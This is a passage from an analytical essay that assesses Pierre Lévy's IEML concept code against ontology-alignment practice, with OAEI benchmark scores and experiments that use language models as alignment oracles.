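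Lévy tried to keep his own languages from shaping the code. He worked with icons for most of the first fifteen years and replaced them with letters only in the last months before publication. He describes the basic divisions as very old ones that he merely collected, and regards the nine concepts from reflection to space as equally valid starting points. The tables still reflect choices, such as deriving the parent from emotion and the chief from society, although a lawyer might well connect parenthood with society too.

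A user who disagrees can express another view of parenthood in a sentence, but IEMLdev's software would still measure that sentence's similarity to other expressions from the relations among the dictionary's words. The measure therefore favours the arrangement of Lévy's dictionary, although he had wanted a way to compare ontologies that favours none of them.

### Whether two coders would write the same USL

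INTLEKT's 2022 essay states that in IEML "a concept has only one expression". IEMLdev likewise rules out synonyms, because two synonyms would have the same spelling. The dictionary's editors can ensure this for its 3,000 words by giving each meaning a single entry. They cannot ensure it for sentences, because a grammar determines which expressions are well formed but leaves the writer to analyze the concept.

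An example from Lévy's own circle shows how two coders could encode the same word differently. *Agentivité épistémique et recherche assistée par IA* (Schneider, Vitali-Rosati and Lévy, 2026) codes the French word *conteuse*, a woman who tells stories, with "communication" as the root, a feminine "storyteller" as the initiator and "story" as the interactant. But "storyteller" is already in the dictionary as one of the nine social roles, and the grammar has an inflection for gender, so a second coder could reasonably write just the feminine of "storyteller". The French keyword would then have two addresses, even if one could argue that the longer expression names an activity and the shorter one a person.

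Coders have more room to disagree about *cadre*. One might begin with the employment status and put the collective agreement under causality, while another might begin with the employee and put autonomy under manner. Neither would be wrong, but a merge would keep their expressions as two concepts.

Schneider and colleagues regard this freedom as a strength. They describe IEML's way of breaking down a concept as flexible and adjustable by the user, unlike Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that gives a sentence one canonical form. This flexibility is useful to a researcher who wants to explore a field, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that each concept has only one expression, which must be true for a universal address to work.

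Their experiments do not settle the matter. They asked three language models to code 360 keywords, and in the main set-up the prompt included 60 examples and 20 words retrieved from the IEML dictionary. The models' codings broke IEML's structural rules, and examples made little difference. All three models were small or dated by 2026, so stronger ones might do better. Six doctoral students also used the authors' tool for ten minutes each, and five corrected codings that a model had proposed. All six knew the developers, which the authors acknowledge as a serious bias. The paper does not report whether any two students coded a keyword in the same way. A direct test would count how often trained coders, working separately on the same few hundred concepts, produce matching USLs.

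### Software, licence and users

In 2006 Lévy described the editing and indexing tools as prototypes or plans. In 2015, VICE's *How the Internet’s Collective Human Intelligence Could Outsmart AI* reported that the programming was still to come. The public code repository dates from March 2016 and is licensed under GPL-3.0, which lets anyone use and modify the code, provided that any modified versions they distribute are under the same terms.

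Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded the last change to the repository in March 2021. By March 2025, 55 people had bookmarked it and seven had made copies to work on. Piwheels, an index of Python packages, lists version 1.0.3, from July 2018, as the latest release. Around mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms counted 109 downloads in a month and one other repository that depended on the package. These figures indicate little programming activity by outsiders, though they do not count people who use IEML through its website.

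In *Semantics, artificial intelligence and collective intelligence*, Lévy (2022) says that IEML has a French and English dictionary, an open-source parser and a platform for editing and sharing ontologies. He adds that a common protocol based on IEML would need continuing research and training. In an undated reply under *My Research in a Nutshell*, he told a reader that no practical tools yet existed for putting IEML concepts into web pages, or for translating the terms of schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to label their content.

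In 2007 Lévy named BIREME, a health information centre in Brazil, as a member of the IEML initiative. The 2026 tool is a Firefox extension that works with Isidore, a search engine for French-language research in the humanities and social sciences. It had 420 keywords translated into IEML when Schneider and colleagues wrote their paper. They knew of no earlier work on automatic translation into the language. Neither their paper nor the 2022 keynote reports a test by people outside the project, or a case in which two organizations used IEML to combine their data.

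## How the critique compares with knowledge-graph practice

Lévy's complaints are familiar to people who build ontologies and knowledge graphs. Hitzler, who helped edit W3C's primer on OWL, blames much of the trouble with the ontologies of the 2000s on ad hoc modelling by people who had no proven design method. Some researchers concluded that nobody could reuse ontologies and hoped that links between simpler datasets would be enough, but the links did not make up for the datasets' shallow schemas.

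Many of the links were also wrong. The OWL relation `owl:sameAs` means that two IRIs name the same thing, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose someone uses it to link `geo:Loire`, which names the river, to a statistics office's identifier for the French department of the same name. A reasoner will infer that the river has about three-quarters of a million inhabitants. Hitzler cites early evidence that many `owl:sameAs` links in open linked data join things that are not exactly the same. Builders of knowledge graphs now tend to doubt the value of links to outside graphs whose quality nobody controls.

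A common code for concepts would fix only part of this. IEML could describe one Loire as a river and the other as an administrative area, and software could then flag the link between them. If both datasets described rivers, the code could not show whether they were the same river, because IEML leaves proper names to references in angle brackets.

Hitzler also recommends a different remedy, consolidation, because he thinks the lack of it is the field's main short-term obstacle. Newcomers find competing approaches, little guidance on which to choose, and popular tools that can be hard to use together even though they all store their data as RDF and OWL. So the format problem is not quite as solved as INTLEKT suggests, and a new language would add another competing approach.

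### Sharing concepts without a universal code

The schema.org vocabulary spread widely while staying simple. Bing, Google and Yahoo! launched it in 2011 and promised better search results to websites that labelled their content with it. A 2015 count that Hitzler cites found its labels on more than 30 per cent of web pages. In 2020 it had only 614 classes and 902 relations. Both mapping agencies could put the Loire and the Allier in its class for rivers. The shared labels would not distinguish a *fleuve* from a *rivière*, though the French agency could keep its own classes alongside them.

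Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers have edited since 2012, handles multiple languages differently. By 2020 it had more than 66 million items, each with an opaque identifier to which editors attach labels in as many languages as they like. Tokyo is Q1490 whether a reader sees "Tokyo", "Tokio" or "東京都". This works well for cities, which speakers of any language can identify, but general concepts are harder. For example, a French editor has to choose a word for the item about rivers, and in strict usage neither *fleuve* nor *rivière* covers all rivers.

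Biomedical researchers share concepts in much more detail. The Gene Ontology dates from 1998. SNOMED CT, a terminology for electronic health records, has roots in the 1960s, and its maintainers have since formalized it fully in OWL. These projects support Wilks's point that specialists can agree on formal concepts, but the work takes a long time and covers only one broad field.

Where vocabularies stay separate, a curator can record how their terms correspond without merging them. SKOS, a W3C vocabulary for thesauri and classification schemes, has a relation called `exactMatch` for concepts that are interchangeable in a wide range of searches, and one called `closeMatch` for concepts that are interchangeable in some. Exact matches carry over from one to the next: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Close matches do not, so small differences cannot build up along a chain. For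 the two personnel files, a curator could write:

```
fr:Cadre   skos:closeMatch   uk:Manager .
```

A search for managers could then suggest *cadres* too, but a reasoner would not infer that Anne is a manager. The statement does not record how the two concepts differ, and a person still had to judge that they were close.

Lévy replies that each of these graphs serves its authors' purposes, such as supporting an encyclopedia (Wikidata) or describing web pages (schema.org). In *Knowledge Representation and Semantic Interoperability with IEML*, Lévy (2024) told a conference of knowledge-graph builders that such a graph models "a local practical world" and that concepts are not conserved from one ontology to another. This description is fair, but a purpose also helps people decide which distinctions matter. A French payroll office needs the category of *cadre*, which a search engine can usually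 do without. Someone coding *cadre* in a universal code has no such guidance on which of its features to include.

Local ontologies can also help people in different disciplines understand one another. In *Les ontologies informatiques au service de la communication interdisciplinaire*, Bodon and Charlet (2020) start from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example of "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to Venus. Two specialists may likewise discuss one thing under two names without noticing. Defining the names does not fully solve this, because every definition uses further words that need defining. Bodon and Charlet therefore propose to build each ontology from a discipline's own texts, by recording how its members use a word and which other words they associate with it. They offer the result as a reference tool for people who have to talk to each other, not as a foundation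 for the disciplines themselves.

In the personnel example, such a tool might show that French documents mention *cadres* alongside collective agreements, while British ones mention managers alongside teams. That could prevent a misunderstanding between the two departments, but it would not combine their files.

### How well software finds correspondences

Lévy says that people add the relations in ontologies "mostly by hand", and in 2024 he repeated that people must define concepts and relations one by one. This describes writing an ontology better than it describes connecting two existing ones. Since 2004, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run public tests of programs that automatically propose alignments between ontologies.

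The testers compare a program's proposals with a reference alignment that they treat as correct. Precision is the share of the proposals that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the program found. The F-measure combines the two:

```
F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the reference contains ten correspondences, and a program proposes eight, of which six are correct. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F-measure is 0.67. A program that proposes only one safe pair will have low recall, and one that proposes every possible pair will have low precision, so both will have a low F-measure.

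Two of the 2025 tests concern organizing academic conferences. In the Conference track, OAEI (2025) compared seven systems on all 21 pairs of seven English-language ontologies. The other track, OAEI's *MultiFarm* (2026), uses translations of these ontologies in 55 pairs of languages. The organizers withhold the translations of two ontologies so that developers cannot tune their systems to them, and the 2025 scores are for matching those two with each other.

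| Test | System | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Conference | LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| MultiFarm | LSMatch | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| MultiFarm | Matcha | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| MultiFarm | LogMap | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MultiFarm | LogMapLt | 0.84 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

LogMap compares names and structure, then uses logic to remove correspondences that would cause contradictions. The two test sets differ, so its fall from 0.64 to 0.18 does not measure the language barrier alone. But OAEI (2025) found that nearly nine in ten of the correspondences LogMap proposed on MultiFarm were correct, and that it missed nine in ten of those it should have found. LogMapLt, a light version that does little more than compare strings, found about four in a thousand of the correct correspondences. Lévy is right that a word's spelling is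 a poor guide to its concept across languages.

People sometimes disagree about whether two terms mean the same thing. OAEI also scores the Conference track against a version of the reference that shows what percentage of a group agreed with each correspondence. Almost no one in the group agreed with some of the correspondences in the standard reference. People who disagree about whether two terms match may well write different IEML expressions for them too.

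A plausible alignment can also cause problems when someone merges the ontologies. Four of the seven systems in the Conference track produced alignments that left some class unable to have members. All seven created new relations between concepts within one of the original ontologies, for example between invited speakers and paper authors, though OAEI cautions that some of these may be true.

Most of the tests involve finding pairs of concepts with the same meaning, but *fleuve* and "river" differ in meaning. Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) report in *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* that LogMap came first of three systems in a track for correspondences beyond equivalence, with an F-measure of only 0.20. Defining a *fleuve* as a watercourse that flows into a sea is a complex correspondence, because it matches one class with a combination of terms. OAEI's 2025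 track for complex correspondences had two entrants, and one did not supply its results in the expected format. "By hand" is still a reasonable description of how mismatches like the river example are repaired.

These scores are about a year old. OAEI (2026) scheduled the next round of results for 30 September 2026.

### What language models add

A matching program can send difficult cases to a language model. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) did this with LogMap on nine pairs of biomedical ontologies in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*. One pair had 79,049 entities on one side and 122,521 on the other, which makes about 9.7 billion possible matches. LogMap settled all but 1,452 of them and left those for the model.

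In each question, the researchers gave a model the names of two entities and their broader categories, sometimes with synonyms, and asked whether the two names meant the same thing. One pair was "alveolus epithelium" and "Alveolar_Epithelium". They tested GPT-4o Mini and four Gemini Flash models, from version 1.5 to 2.5, on all nine tasks, and open-weight models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families on one. Asking the commercial models a thousand questions cost between one and four US cents.

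With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models, the average F-measure rose from 0.737 to 0.749. Precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, while recall fell from 0.691 to 0.683. The model can reject bad matches but cannot recover good ones that LogMap never sent it. In most tasks, LogMap did about as well with the model as with a simulated expert who answered one question in five wrongly. On the ontology pair with 9.7 billion possible matches, the model rejected more than half of the correct matches it saw, and the F-measure fell.

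Another version of LogMap did better without a language model. LogMapBio searches BioPortal, a collection of biomedical ontologies, for a third ontology that can link the two being matched. If a term in each of the two matches the same term in the third, the program can propose that those two terms match. On a catalogue of genetic disorders and an ontology of rare diseases, this raised recall from 0.456 to 0.609, whereas the language model raised it only to 0.476. LogMapBio ranked first overall in OAEI's 2025 track for large biomedical ontologies, and the version with Gemini 2.5 came second.

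LogMapBio's success supports Lévy's view that an intermediary helps to connect ontologies. But its intermediaries are ordinary ontologies that people wrote for other purposes, and the program can choose different ones for each task.

Agent-OM gives language models a larger role. It collects each entity's name, description and relations, uses them to find candidate matches, and has a model check those matches. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025), in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, used GPT-4o for small tasks, GPT-4o mini for MultiFarm and Llama 3 8B for the largest ontologies. They found that matching worked better within one language than across two, and that matching across two worked better if one was English. OAEI did not publish the system's MultiFarm scores, because of platform or communication problems.

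Qiang and colleagues also warn that codes used as names can confuse language models, because the codes have no meaning in natural language. IEML expressions would cause the same problem for a model that had not learned IEML, such as those Schneider and colleagues tested.

Words can mislead models too. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) describes a small test on upper ontologies used in defence. Given a class in one ontology, a model had to find its counterpart in another or answer that there was none. Qwen3-Coder-30B got six of twelve questions right, and a version with specialized training got seven. Both wrongly matched "Event" in one ontology with the identically labelled "event" in another. The paper concludes that models are useful for suggesting matches between upper ontologies but poor at judging them. Twelve questions are too few to compare the two versions, but the mistake is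 the one Lévy would expect when labels are arbitrary strings.

All these models are now old or small, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But a better model would still not recover the matches that LogMap never passes to it, or settle the cases where people disagree.

### Lévy's changing view of language models

In 2022 Lévy argued for an unambiguous code partly because machines, in his view, do not understand meaning. In his 2024 keynote he still held that machines cannot use context to resolve ambiguity, and said that neural models "can't organize a world". He also wanted those models to translate ordinary language into IEML so that users would not have to learn it.

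These two positions are hard to reconcile. A program that translates *cadre* into the right IEML expression must work out from context whether the writer means an employee or a picture frame. If it can do that reliably, it can also help link `fr:Cadre` to `uk:Manager` directly.

His later essays give AI models more credit. *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (Lévy, 2025) maintains that only the material form of signs exists for machines, and that human readers supply the meaning. But Lévy accepts that, with enough data and computing power, models can capture the relation between texts and the meanings people find in them. He counts himself among the ontologists whose knowledge graphs correct the probabilistic side of AI. *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (January 2026) describes generative AI as a "statistical compression" of digital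 memory.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition*, Lévy (2026) writes that the digital world needed a "properly linguistic and conversational layer" as well as a logical one, and that AI now provides it. In his view, AI masters grammar and paradigms, and identifies "without difficulty" what a pronoun refers to, which depends on context. He still doubts that AI has intentionality, that is, that its words are directed at the world.

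None of these three essays mentions IEML, although Lévy has not abandoned it. The website that hosts his essay *Humanism and artificial intelligence* (2025) still offers the IEML grammar, dictionary and editor, and he co-wrote the 2026 paper on coding keywords. But he now uses language models for some of the work he designed IEML to do.

Lévy's remaining doubts about machine understanding barely support IEML in particular, because a program that expands an IEML formula into a table also handles only the form of signs. The practical question is whether its output is more reliable than a language model's. Lévy's better argument, made in 2024, was that explicit models are transparent and explainable. A curator can inspect an IEML expression, and it stays the same until somebody edits it, but this is also true of an OWL or SKOS alignment that a language model proposed and a curator approved.

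Language models also weaken the argument that a common code saves labour. At 1,500 questions per alignment and three cents per thousand questions, using a model to compare all 4,950 pairs of a hundred ontologies would cost about $220. People would still have to check the results, which would cost far more. A common code could reduce the checking if different coders used it consistently.
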